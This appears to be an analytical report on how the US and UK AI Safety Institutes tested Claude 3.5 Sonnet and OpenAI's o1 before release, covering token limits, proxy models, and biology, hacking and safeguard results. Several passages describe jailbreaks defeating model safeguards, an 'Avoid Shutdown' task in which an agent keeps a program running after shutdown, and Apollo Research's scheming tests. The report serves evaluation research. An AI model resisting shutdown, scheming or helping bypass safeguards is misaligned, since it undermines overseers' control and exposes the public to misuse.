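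The hacking results matter most for misuse testing. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) expresses them as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the trend over the previous year look roughly 60% steeper. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. The institute estimates that one simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

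These findings do not show that the institutes underestimated the models of 2024. According to UK AISI, extra tokens rarely changed results until recently, because many models got stuck early and stayed stuck. That began to change with models from around November 2025, so a modest token limit hid less of a model's ability in 2024 than the same limit does today.

It's also debatable how much of the problem comes from short windows. At 50 million tokens, the average hacking run cost UK AISI about $10. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its set would cost roughly $3,500, which is little for a government laboratory. Time is a tighter limit than money, because a model works through a long attempt step by step and more computers can't speed it up. McFadyen and colleagues equate 3.3 hours on one of the programming benchmarks with up to 7.3 million tokens. At that pace, a 50-million-token attempt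 would take almost a day. That still fits into a week, but if something goes wrong there may be no time to repeat it.

Testers could instead divide the tokens among several short, parallel attempts. In the same study, replacing one long attempt with ten short ones raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and the two programming benchmarks, which involve many steps with tools, short attempts raised it by only 3 to 6 points, and only near the highest token limits. At lower limits, one long attempt did better. Hacking tasks have a similar structure, so short attempts may be a poor substitute there too, though the study did not test this.

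Quick tests seem better at ranking models than at finding a model's upper limit. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart with only 20 runs of up to 1 million tokens each, while the full evaluation takes 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a model could solve, either from limited data or from older models' results.

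One point in favor of UK AISI's design is that the light tier mostly needs to rank models, because testers look further at a model when it has overtaken its predecessors. But newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a low token limit understates the improvement between generations, and testers may decide that a model needs no closer examination.

### Testing an earlier version of the model

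In October 2024, UK AISI was considering another way to gain time. Testers would do most of their work on a "proxy" model, one that is available earlier and similar enough to the one the company plans to release. They could spend several weeks on the proxy, then use the short window before launch to check that the finished model gives much the same results. The institute acknowledged that nobody had worked out how to define "similar enough" or validate the results.

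Later experience gives reasons to doubt that an older version of a model is a good proxy for a newer one. Anthropic gave UK AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Testers who had used the older version as a proxy would have understated the newer one's capabilities. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly within the 20 business days before release, so longer access carries some of the same risk. However, the versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic shared behaved much like the released model, though these were late versions.

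A proxy is probably more useful for some tests than for others. If an early version can carry out an attack, the finished model most likely can too, so a worrying result is still informative. A reassuring result is less informative because later training may add abilities. A proxy may be almost useless for testing safeguards if the company adds its protections shortly before launch.

Proxies, unlike preregistration, would give testers time to respond to odd behaviour they saw in an early version. They could design a test for it, try it on reference models, have it reviewed and run it on the finished model. The test would then be an established evaluation by the time the final window opened, even though the model's own behaviour had prompted it. A company would have to hand over unfinished models weeks earlier than it otherwise would, and the voluntary agreements, as far as their published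 terms show, did not require this.

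## The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first model that US AISI and UK AISI tested together before its release. Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published a technical report of nearly 50 pages, *Joint Pre-Deployment Test*, on 19 November. The report is detailed enough to check, for each test, how much the institutes had prepared before they received the model and how much they did afterward.

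Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results, so "joint" slightly overstates the arrangement. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results are for Anthropic model* (2024), a trade report from the same day, put the word in quotation marks. The tests covered four domains: biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and safeguards.

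Staff started with trial runs on a "development set" of practice tasks that did not count toward the results. They read the output for problems that held the model back, and changed the prompts or the virtual environment to fix them. Then they ran the full tests. The reference models were the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, though not every test included all three. Staff had tuned their software mainly for the two versions of Claude, so small leads over OpenAI's models are weak evidence that Claude was more capable.

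### Biology

US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions that Jon Laurent and colleagues released in July 2024. The questions resemble everyday laboratory work more than a textbook exam, with tasks such as finding the mistake in a protocol or interpreting a figure from a research paper. US AISI's main analysis covered five of the eight question sets, or 1,166 questions.

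| Question set | Questions | Subject | New Claude compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | DNA and protein sequences | Slightly better, with software tools |
| TableQA | 244 | Tables in research papers | Similar |
| FigQA | 181 | Figures in research papers | Significantly worse |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Errors in laboratory protocols | Significantly worse |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Joining and copying pieces of DNA | Significantly worse, even with tools |

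The human experts could use software for the sequence and cloning questions. To make the comparison fairer, US AISI gave the models a Python interpreter with biology packages. The tools clearly improved the scores of the new Claude and o1-preview on the sequence questions, but had no clear effect on the cloning questions. Without the tools, the new Claude scored well below the experts on every question set except the one on tables.

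The human scores are partly estimates. Experts could skip questions, while US AISI required the models to choose an answer. For each question an expert skipped, the institute credited the average score for a random guess.

In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) describe some concessions in their original benchmark. For example, it used multiple-choice questions, which were easy to grade, and showed models a figure by itself instead of making them find it in a paper. Models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on the new version, which removed such help. The 2024 scores therefore probably overstate how useful the models would have been in a laboratory. US AISI recognised part of this problem at the time, writing that a model can sometimes reach the right answer by eliminating the wrong ones.

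UK AISI also tested the model in biology, but did not publish what it found.

### Cyberattack

UK AISI ran 47 hacking challenges. Its staff and outside specialists had written 32 of them privately, and it had adapted the other 15 from CSAW, a public competition for university students. Much of this collection was months old. UK AISI had already reported results from 12 CSAW challenges and ten private ones in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, a post from May 2024. It had more than tripled the number of private challenges by October, probably in the months before it received the new Claude.

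Experts rated the difficulty of each challenge by the kind of person who could solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. The scores are Pass@10, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in ten attempts. The new Claude solved 90% of the 29 tasks at the non-expert level, compared with 82% for the June version and 52% for GPT-4o. On the 14 apprentice tasks it scored 36%, compared with 29% for the June version and 0% for GPT-4o.

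At apprentice level, the new Claude solved five tasks, one more than the earlier version. No model solved any of the three vulnerability-discovery tasks rated above that level. The new Claude also failed all eight of the harder tasks in planning and carrying out attacks, but UK AISI felt it could not draw strong conclusions there because it had not designed the automated tests to cover that area fully.

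US AISI used Cybench, a public benchmark from Stanford University. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, published in August 2024) collects 40 challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Each challenge has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team needed in the competition, ranging from two minutes to almost 25 hours. US AISI ran every challenge ten times on each of four models, or 1,600 attempts in total.

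The new Claude solved 13 tasks (32.5%, Pass@10) and the best reference model solved 14 (35%), again a difference of one task. The new Claude's average success rate on single attempts was slightly higher than o1-preview's, at 26.5% against 25.8%. Both differences are well within the margin of error. The hardest challenge that any model solved had taken the fastest human team 75 minutes.

A comparison with the Stanford results shows how much an established test's outcome can depend on how testers run it. Zhang and colleagues had found that, without hints, the June version of Claude solved no challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. US AISI tested the same version on the same challenges, and in seven of ten attempts the model solved one that had taken the fastest team 20 minutes. US AISI had used different agent software, fixed bugs in some challenges, and allowed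 up to 100 messages per attempt.

The limit of 100 messages seems to have been high enough in 2024, because cutting it to 50 would have lowered the new Claude's success rate by less than one percentage point.

UK AISI also did hacking tests by hand. It picked three challenges of at least apprentice level, and specialists tested how much human help the model would need to solve them. The specialists gave hints about the solution or corrected the model's work when it got stuck.

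- In the hardest of the three, the model consistently found two of the three weaknesses. It could not complete the central part of the attack, even with extra hints.
- In another, it sometimes identified the right weakness but could not exploit it. It still failed after the specialists gave it the strategy and part of the code.
- In the last, it explored the network and made a correct plan, which it then could not carry out.

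These sessions gave the institute more information than a score of zero would have. They suggest that the model had more difficulty carrying out an attack than working out what to attack, although three tasks are too few to be sure.

Cybench stopped being a useful test of the best models within about a year and a half. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved every challenge in a subset of 35 on every attempt, and that Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem across the field. An established evaluation saves testers time only while it is still hard enough, so they must keep building new ones between releases.

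### Software and AI development

US AISI used MLAgentBench, which Huang, Vora and colleagues published in October 2023, to test the model's ability to do AI development. In each task, an agent must build or improve a solution to a machine learning problem. In one, the agent trains a program to identify marine wildlife in underwater photographs. US AISI scaled the scores so that 0% matched a simple starting solution and 100% generally matched the best result a human had achieved.

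The new Claude averaged 57%. The best reference model, the June version of Claude, scored 48% according to the institutes' summary and 46% according to their detailed results. The institutes found no statistically significant improvement in either case. The new model had the highest average on six of the nine tasks.

US AISI left out four of MLAgentBench's 13 tasks because they came with little or no starter code, not because testers were in a hurry. Each attempt ended after 60 messages, and the agent would have spent much of it getting a first solution to work. A low score might then have reflected trouble with setup more than a lack of skill in machine learning. Staff also rewrote the instructions for the other nine tasks so that the agent wouldn't waste messages finding out what it had to do.

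UK AISI used 14 "task families", each a group of similar tasks that measure one ability. Some tasks would take a skilled person five minutes and others up to 20 hours. UK AISI had adapted just over half of the families from METR. Others came from public sources, including GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants that often require web browsing. UK AISI had used METR and GAIA tasks in the tests it reported in May.

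| Area | New Claude | June Claude | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| General reasoning | 47% | 29% | 35% |
| Machine learning | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The machine learning figures come from only two tasks, and the software average hides some large differences. The June version completed one of the longer tasks, building a fake online service that steals users' access keys, in 50% of attempts, compared with 20% for the new model. Each model made only 20 attempts, so part of that gap could be chance.

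UK AISI reported problems with this part of the test. Staff had not run some tasks the intended number of times. Their records did not always distinguish a failure by the model from a technical fault, so they may have counted some faults as failures. They also did not read every attempt to check the automatic scores. They believed they had fixed most of these errors. A longer window would have allowed more checking and repeat runs, but UK AISI did not blame the schedule, and teams can make such mistakes even when they have enough time.

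Staff read the model's work on a subset of tasks. On one that required removing duplicates from a large set of sentences, they noticed that the new Claude tried a wider variety of solutions than the other models but didn't test its programs on a small sample first. The institute made this observation about how the model worked without having prepared a test for it.

### Safeguards

The safeguard tests measured how often "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's protections, led the new Claude to answer requests it should refuse. Both institutes used HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. UK AISI added two sets of its own, Criminal Activity and AgentHarm. It had consulted the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing, on Criminal Activity. It had worked with the security company Gray Swan AI on AgentHarm, a set of tasks in which an agent uses several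 tools to do something malicious.

UK AISI had prepared its main attack against the June version of Claude, and it had not adapted any of its attacks to the new model. Compliance in the table is the share of requests that the model helped with.

| Requests | June Claude, one attempt | New Claude, one attempt | New Claude, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.7% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
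| Criminal Activity | 97.1% | 71.8% | 85.3% |

The attack's lower scores on the new Claude may mean that the model's safeguards are somewhat stronger, or only that the attack suited it less well, since an attack usually works best on the model it was made for. Other attacks gave mixed results, with one public attack working more often on the new version than on the old and another working less often.

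When the new Claude was tested as an agent, a simple attack raised its compliance on AgentHarm from 12.9% to 84.4%. UK AISI also used ordinary science questions to check whether its main attack made the model less capable. Accuracy hardly changed, at 60.1% with the attack and 60.6% without it.

US AISI tried four attacks, some from the public internet and some that its British counterpart had supplied or altered. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness to a malicious user. Without an attack, 98% of the answers scored 1, but with each of the four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

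The institutes concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined user, which was in line with earlier research on other models. In May, UK AISI had also found that all the models it attacked were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. The old attacks were enough to answer the main question of whether the protections would hold, but they couldn't show how much more effective an attack made for the new model would have been.

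### What the institutes had ready and what they added

Nearly all the main question and task sets were established evaluations, or at least drew on material that predated the test.

| Test | Who built it | Existed by |
|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench | Outside researchers | October 2023 |
| HarmBench | Outside researchers | May 2024 or earlier |
| UK AISI's hacking challenges | UK AISI, outside specialists and CSAW | May 2024, in part |
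| UK AISI's task families | METR, UK AISI and others | May 2024, in part |
| LAB-Bench | Outside researchers | July 2024 |
| Cybench | Stanford researchers | August 2024 |
| AgentHarm | UK AISI and Gray Swan AI | 2024 |
| Criminal Activity | UK AISI, with Home Office advice | Not disclosed |

US AISI was less than a year old and had built none of the four benchmarks it used. Public benchmarks let it test in four domains without first spending months writing tasks. UK AISI had been building its own tests for longer and relied on them more. Both institutes depended on established evaluations, and neither seems to have created a new set of tasks for this model.

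The staff did plenty of other work, however. Experts probed the model's hacking abilities, and US AISI's use of biology software was new enough that NIST called it a pilot. Staff ran the tools several times, read the logs to see what went wrong and adjusted the setup. The institutes also corrected bugs in a few tasks after the full runs. Fixing two faults in UK AISI's hacking software raised the model's scores, so a team that had only run the tests and recorded the results would have underestimated the model.

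Grading took manual work too. UK AISI checked at least 80 randomly chosen answers for most combinations of model, attack and question set, and went through all the AgentHarm results by hand. US AISI started with an existing automated grader but found that it often gave top marks to answers that staff thought were not very helpful. Staff then scored 50 examples themselves and improved the grader until it agreed with them reasonably well. Some of these examples were answers from the new Claude, so staff must have done part of this work after getting access to the model. They may have done some of it in the four weeks between the model's release and the report.

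The grader was a "helpful-only" version of the new Claude, which does not refuse harmful requests and is not available to the public. US AISI therefore had deeper access than the post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred for the British test in June. The institutes mention this version only as a grader, so they may not have used it in the biology or hacking tests.

Staff did all of this new work in a limited period, which rules out the claim that short windows restrict testers entirely to established evaluations. The work fits a weaker version of that claim, because staff improved tools, grading and follow-up for subjects they already had tests for and did not add any new subjects.

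### Which gaps came from lack of time

The institutes called their findings preliminary and listed many ways future tests could improve. They linked only some of these improvements to the length of the test.

| What was missing | Explanation or context the institutes gave |
|---|---|
| Stronger and more varied jailbreaks | More time to develop them could help |
| More elicitation and other agent designs | A longer period and more resources would allow more |
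| Social engineering, malicious code and knowledge of critical infrastructure, three of UK AISI's nine cyber areas | The task set did not cover them, and other methods might suit some of them better |
| Human uplift studies in a laboratory | Multiple-choice scores say too little once a model matches experts |
| Direct tests of knowledge about biological weapons | US AISI tested only practical research tasks |
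| Harder hacking tasks | Most existing tasks were at the two easiest levels of skill |
| Better human comparisons | Competition results are only a rough guide to how people perform |

The institutes described the effect of limited time most clearly when discussing elicitation. Because the testing period was limited, they expected real users to find ways of improving the model's performance and bypassing its safeguards that testers had missed. They planned more extensive tests after release, as far as their agreements allowed. NIST added that a longer test with more resources could also have widened the scope of the findings, but did not specify which subjects such a test would have added.

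The other gaps mostly reflect tests that did not exist yet or methods that didn't suit the question. Even with another week, UK AISI could not have filled the gap in social engineering without a way to measure how well a model manipulates people. Automated tasks are poorly suited to that, and the institute suggested expert probing or uplift studies instead. A longer window would have helped indirectly by leaving time for these slower methods.

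Better jailbreaks require time with the model, while harder hacking tasks mainly require preparation before testing begins. In 2024 the institutes had too little testing time and too little preparation, but only the lack of testing time supports the claim that short windows favored established misuse evaluations.

Spending also limited the test. The institutes spent far less on the models' attempts than they would have spent paying people to do the same tasks. They warned that the results might understate what a model could do with a larger budget, and that warning would also have applied to a longer test with the same spending limits.

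### Three domains on misuse

The institutes ran the biology, cyberattack and safeguards tests to learn about misuse, though they pointed out that many of the biology and hacking skills also have legitimate uses.

Software and AI development is harder to classify. The institutes tested it partly because they were concerned about misuse, since a model that can't carry out a cyberattack might still help someone build another model that can. They also worried that faster AI development would make it harder for safety research to keep up. In its May post, UK AISI had linked agent tasks to both misuse and "inadvertent misalignment", in which a model does things people did not intend. The tests measured only whether a model could do long tasks alone, which matters for both risks.

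Three quarters of the domains in the published test concerned misuse, and the test included no alignment evaluation. The institutes' suggestions for future work don't include tests for deception or similar behaviour either, though they would have been an obvious place to mention such a test if the institutes had dropped one for lack of time. This is only limited evidence that they hadn't, because they organised the suggestions by domain and mostly discussed how to improve the tests they had run, so they could easily have left out a domain they hadn't tested.

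### Reactions to the results

The results gave outsiders little reason to think the new model was much more dangerous than the ones already on sale. The blogger thezvi summarized them in *AI #91*, writing that the model was "scored as slightly more dangerous than before".

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was much more alarmed. It pointed out that the model could work with DNA and protein sequences at an expert level and that public jailbreaks could defeat its safeguards, and argued that such a failure would lead to a recall in any other industry. It also noted that the testers had limited time and resources, and called on Congress to formally authorise US AISI.

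The group was right about the safeguards, in which both institutes found serious weaknesses using publicly available methods. It read the biology results more selectively. The new Claude beat the experts only on sequences, and only with tools. It did significantly worse than the experts on laboratory protocols and cloning, which US AISI considered just as relevant to biological risk. US AISI also hadn't asked the model about weapons, so the published results don't show whether it would help someone make one.

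### The unpublished British results

UK AISI's biology results might have settled some of this, but UK AISI has not published them. It wrote that it was not publishing its findings in this area "at this time" and gave no reason.

UK AISI had published biology results before. Its May post compared five models on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, with open answers instead of multiple choice. Most did about as well as human experts, who could search the web and take up to an hour per question. The post called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, so readers could not tell which company had made which. The November report could not hide the model's identity in this way because it was about one named model. UK AISI may have left the biology results out of that report to avoid connecting a dangerous ability to a particular product, or because the new tests were more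 sensitive than the old ones.

The British biology work may have gone beyond questions and answers. In May UK AISI was already running human uplift studies, developing longer tasks in scientific planning, and working with government experts to test directly for the abilities most relevant to national security. It isn't known whether any of this was ready for the new Claude, but the institutes may have done uplift studies and direct tests of weapons knowledge, two of the gaps in the published report, without including them there.

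Later publications have added only general information. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, combines results from many models and is not meant for comparing particular ones. The institute says that in late 2024 it first saw models write feasible instructions for certain laboratory experiments. The upgraded Claude and o1 both came out in those months, but UK AISI did not name the models. If the upgraded Claude was one of them, its public results on LAB-Bench, where it did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, were more reassuring than the private ones.

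The withheld results were from work in biology, so publishing them would almost certainly raise the estimated share of the test that concerned misuse. It could also lower the estimated share that was quick and automated, if experts spent days with the model or volunteers used it in a study.

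## The joint test of OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI had tested it beforehand, again during "a limited period", and published their technical report on 18 December. The release came 44 days after Anthropic released the upgraded Claude and 16 days after the institutes published their report on that model, so some of the same staff were probably writing up the first test while they prepared or ran the second.

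This left little time to build new evaluations, and the institutes mostly reused existing ones. US AISI ran Cybench, LAB-Bench and MLAgentBench again, and UK AISI ran its 47 hacking challenges and its software task families. UK AISI again did not publish its biology findings.

### What the institutes added and dropped

In the Claude report, US AISI had suggested that open questions might show a model's knowledge more clearly than multiple choice, and it tested this on o1. Staff took 40 questions from each of five types about DNA and protein sequences and removed the answer options. They chose types with a single clear answer, such as the number of pieces an enzyme would cut a strand of DNA into, so that software could still grade the results. Without the options, o1 and most of the reference models generally did worse. Many of o1's wrong answers were very close. For example, it gave the length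 of a copied piece of DNA as 380 instead of 379.

US AISI also had o1 answer each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and scored its most frequent answer. By this measure, o1 with software tools matched the human experts. Staff did not repeat the exercise with the 600 sequence questions because of the financial cost, not a lack of time. It would have taken 12,000 answers per model, compared with 660 for the cloning questions.

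For the hacking tests, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency joined US AISI's experts in reading transcripts of the models' attempts. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the Cybench challenges were, and on what the models did well and badly. The technical report has no separate section on their conclusions.

UK AISI's o1 results include three task families that are missing from the Claude report. In one, the model works out the rule behind a function, and in another it finds the mistake in a different agent's work. The third, "Avoid Shutdown", is relevant to loss of control. UK AISI adapted all three from METR. It had excluded some tasks from the Claude results because of problems with the data, so its staff may already have been familiar with these families.

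All of these additions started from existing material, which is why a team could make them in a few weeks.

The biggest change was the absence of a safeguards domain. US AISI and UK AISI said the version of o1 they tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release. That would have been a good reason to report no safeguard tests, but they did not say whether it was the reason.

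Lack of time is another possible reason, but a weaker one, because UK AISI had tested the new Claude's safeguards without adapting any of its attacks to that model and could have tried the same on o1.

The published domains did not include safeguards, so two of the three concerned misuse, compared with three of four in the Claude test. If a short testing window caused this omission, it kept the institutes from running a set of misuse evaluations.

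### The results

Overall, o1 performed about as well as the reference models, except on hacking challenges that involved cryptography, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, US AISI and UK AISI's online summary of the joint test. The reference models were o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though not every test included all four.

| Test | o1 | Best reference model |
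|---|---|---|
| Cybench (Pass@10) | 45% | 35% |
| UK hacking challenges, non-expert level (Pass@10) | 79% | 90% |
| UK hacking challenges, apprentice level (Pass@10) | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench (average score) | 48% | 49% |
| UK software tasks (single attempts) | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning tasks (single attempts) | 57% | 58% |

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, four more than the best reference model. It solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. Those three had taken the fastest human teams 36, 42 and 65 minutes. o1 solved one of them in all ten attempts and another in only one.

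The limit of 100 messages per attempt may have held o1 back. In the Claude test, halving the limit would have made almost no difference to the new Claude's score, but US AISI found that o1 kept solving more challenges at message counts where the other models had largely stopped improving. Reusing an established evaluation saves time, but its old settings may not suit a new kind of model.

Without software tools, o1 scored below the human experts on every biology question set except the one on tables. With tools, it came close to the experts on the sequence questions, where the new Claude had done slightly better than them.

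o1's apprentice-level hacking score is uncertain because the institutes published two figures. The opening summary of the technical report gives 46%, equal to the best reference model's score, while the detailed results and the online summary give 36%. Solving six of the 13 tasks at this level gives 46%, but no whole number of solved tasks gives 36%. That figure is also o1's score on vulnerability discovery alone, so someone may have copied it into the wrong place. The institutes published the report within two weeks of the model's release, and the short schedule may have contributed to the error, though such errors also happen when there is more time.

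### Faults in the version the institutes received

US AISI and UK AISI had trouble getting o1 to use tools. In an agent task, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the testers' software turns it into a command and runs it. If the format is wrong, the software can't run the request, and the model may fail a task it could otherwise have done. The early version of o1 had several problems of this kind, so staff changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors.

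These repairs took up part of the testing window. With Claude, staff had fixed problems on practice tasks, run the full tests and then corrected a few remaining bugs. With o1, problems remained after the full run, so staff returned to the practice tasks, made more changes and ran the full tests again. For o1 alone, a complete run consisted of 400 attempts at Cybench and about 11,300 at UK AISI's task families. The runs were mostly automated, but staff had to find the faults and design the fixes.

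Charnock and colleagues count the chance to rerun and debug tests among the benefits of a longer window. The institutes managed to do both in the time they had, but this took days they could have used for other work. They did not say how many days it took.

Even after the repairs, the faults may have lowered some scores. The clearest possible example is a task family called Bugged Tools, which UK AISI took from a public OpenAI test. The model answers questions using tools that may have bugs, and when it notices a bug, it has to give a correct answer instead of the tool's. o1 succeeded in 24% of single attempts, compared with 72% for the new Claude. Chance can't explain the gap, because UK AISI ran 10,000 attempts per model.

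The institutes did not explain this low score. It seems unlikely that o1 simply lacked the ability, because its earlier version, o1-preview, scored 73%. Since the test was about tools, trouble with them is a more natural explanation, but nobody has shown that it was the cause.

UK AISI's headline average for software engineering includes Bugged Tools, even though the report lists that task under general reasoning. Without it, o1 would average 54% and the new Claude 66%, and the gap would shrink from 17 points to 12.

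A comparison of single and repeated attempts also suggests that o1 was failing intermittently. Across UK AISI's shorter tasks, it succeeded in 55% of single attempts, less than o1-preview (60%) or the new Claude (58%). With ten attempts on most tasks, its score rose to 84%, the highest of the four models compared. Occasional formatting errors would produce this pattern, but so would greater variation in o1's answers.

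The institutes expected that a version of o1 better optimised for tools might do better on many of the tests.

### What UK AISI could not do in the time

UK AISI's discussion of its hacking results provides the most direct evidence in either joint test of the effect of limited time. UK AISI wrote that, given the time constraints and other limitations of the exercise, it was "not able to provide an assessment of the ceiling of capabilities for o1". It added that with more time, further elicitation and manual probing would have produced more insightful results.

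UK AISI tried only one type of agent and did not tailor it to individual tasks, so a failed challenge did not prove that o1 lacked the ability.

The o1 technical report reflects the shortage of manual probing. It contains no sessions like those in which specialists had guided Claude through three hacking challenges. It does mention additional tests of o1-preview, which found that the model could warn users when a hacking technique might set off security alerts and advise them on how to avoid this. Instead of testing o1 for the same ability, UK AISI thought that it could probably do this too, because it had done better than o1-preview on the automated tasks in that area.

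US AISI and UK AISI may still have done some probing of o1. They list probing among their methods in the online summary, and it could have been part of the unpublished biology work.

This statement is good evidence that a short window favored quick, established tests over slower ones. UK AISI had done expert probing a few weeks earlier, considered it useful and named time as a reason for not doing more. But expert probing of a model's hacking skills is also a misuse evaluation, so the statement shows that time pressure changed how UK AISI tested for misuse, not that it kept UK AISI from testing for deception or anything else.

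The shortage of harder hacking tasks, as in the Claude test, had little to do with the short testing window. UK AISI had only two expert-level tasks and none at the level of a state-backed attacker. It found tasks at that higher level inherently difficult to prepare because such attackers are so sophisticated and well resourced.

### The "Avoid Shutdown" task

One of the added task families, Avoid Shutdown, sounds much closer to alignment than anything in the Claude report. The agent has to make sure that a program will write a particular value to a file after the agent itself has shut down. An adversary program may try to prevent this, for example by ending processes that the agent started. In one version, the agent can't see the adversary's code.

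UK AISI classed the family as software engineering work that would take a human expert an estimated 5 to 30 minutes. The family had 28 variants, and each model attempted every variant ten times.

| Model | Single attempts | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 11% | 57% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 21% |
| New Claude | 21% | 71% |
| June Claude | 19% | 68% |

The task is relevant to loss of control, because a model that could keep a process running despite someone's efforts to stop it would be harder to switch off. But it isn't an alignment evaluation, because the agent was only following instructions. The same skill would help a criminal keep malicious software running on a victim's computer, so the task could equally count as a misuse evaluation.

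The short testing window did not prevent US AISI and UK AISI from running a test related to loss of control once the test existed. They cite METR's private task suite from 2023 as the source of the task, so METR had done most of the work of inventing it long before o1 arrived. Scoring was automatic, and the institutes fitted 280 attempts per model into a window in which staff also had to run the full tests twice.

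The institutes did not discuss the Avoid Shutdown result separately. The online summary reports a software score of 50% without indicating that it includes Avoid Shutdown.

### Two sets of scores for the same Claude

The institutes used the upgraded Claude as a reference model for o1, so they tested it twice within a few months. The two sets of scores give some idea of how much results can vary for the same model.

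| Test of the upgraded Claude | Claude report | o1 report |
|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench (average score) | 57% | 49% |
| Cybench (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK hacking challenges, non-expert level (Pass@10) | 90% | 90% |
| UK hacking challenges, apprentice level (Pass@10) | 36% | 46% |
| UK software tasks (single attempts) | 66% | 67% |
| Building a fake service that steals access keys (single attempts) | 20% | 60% |

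The fall on MLAgentBench is odd, because US AISI had made some of the settings more generous. Each attempt could now last 100 messages instead of 60. The change from nine tasks to eight doesn't explain the fall, because Claude's score dropped from 58% to 49% on the eight shared tasks. The June version of Claude dropped from 44% to 30% on the same tasks.

A new time limit is a more likely cause. In the first test, US AISI let each attempt run for up to ten hours, and most finished within four. In the second, an attempt ended after two hours of running tools. Several tasks involve training a machine learning model, which takes time, and on one image recognition task the new Claude fell from 79% to 53%. A two-hour limit would also have made the benchmark easier to fit into a short window, but US AISI gave no reason for the change.

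Claude solved five of 14 apprentice-level hacking tasks in the first test and six of 13 in the second. Its score rose ten points, but only because it solved one more task and the test had one fewer.

The fake service is a single task, and Claude attempted it only ten times in the second test. The June version led in the first test, but the new version was slightly ahead in the second, by 60% to 50%. The earlier gap was therefore probably due largely to chance.

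The model may also have differed slightly, because the institutes had first tested a pre-release version and used the version on Amazon's cloud service for the o1 test.

US AISI and UK AISI noted that their margins of error do not show how much the results might change with a different agent design. Scores from separate reports are therefore a poor basis for comparing models. On MLAgentBench, o1 and Claude performed about equally under the same settings, but comparing o1's 48% with Claude's earlier 57% would make o1 seem well behind. The institutes avoided this mistake by retesting the reference models, which is straightforward with automated tests but much harder with expert probing.

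### Tests of o1 by outside groups

Other testers examined o1 before release for behaviour that the institutes' report does not cover. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes work with OpenAI to test the model for scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a paper published alongside OpenAI's system card, Apollo found several leading models capable of scheming and concluded that developers could no longer argue that models in general lacked the ability. METR tested how well an earlier version of o1 could work on its own, including on AI research. Apollo's update does not give the length of its access to o1, so it is unclear whether Apollo had more time than the institutes.

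Apollo could build on earlier work. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes results from an Apollo assessment that used 14 tasks to test whether GPT-4o could reason about itself and about others' beliefs. A scheming model would need both abilities. Apollo used basic agents and put only modest effort into elicitation, so this was a fairly light test. It included a question set that UK AISI had written.

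UK AISI therefore had at least one quick test related to scheming before it tested o1, so lack of time is a poor explanation for why the published results don't include one. The question set measured only whether a model could follow what people in short stories believe, and UK AISI may have considered that too indirect a measure of deception to report. It may also have seen no need to duplicate Apollo Research's work, since Apollo had expanded its partnership with the institute in the second half of 2024.

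## Priorities set in advance, and tests without a launch deadline

In October 2024, UK AISI said it focused its testing on the risks with the greatest potential for harm and on areas where government has its own expertise, "such as in national security domains". It said it also avoided work that others were already doing. None of these reasons depends on how long testers have with a model. If the institutes chose their tests for these reasons, the joint tests would have covered much the same subjects even if testers had had six months.

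An explanation published that late could be a rationalisation of what the institute had ended up doing, so it matters when the priorities first appeared.

### Which came first

The British government named misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems as the three main areas of risk in a discussion paper on frontier AI published before the Bletchley summit of November 2023.

Staff had also started misuse tests by then. Besides the cyberattack study with Trail of Bits, they compared models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60%. They also worked with the company Faculty AI to try to get past models' safeguards, and basic prompting worked immediately. The AI Safety Institute described these projects on 9 February 2024 in its first published approach to evaluations.

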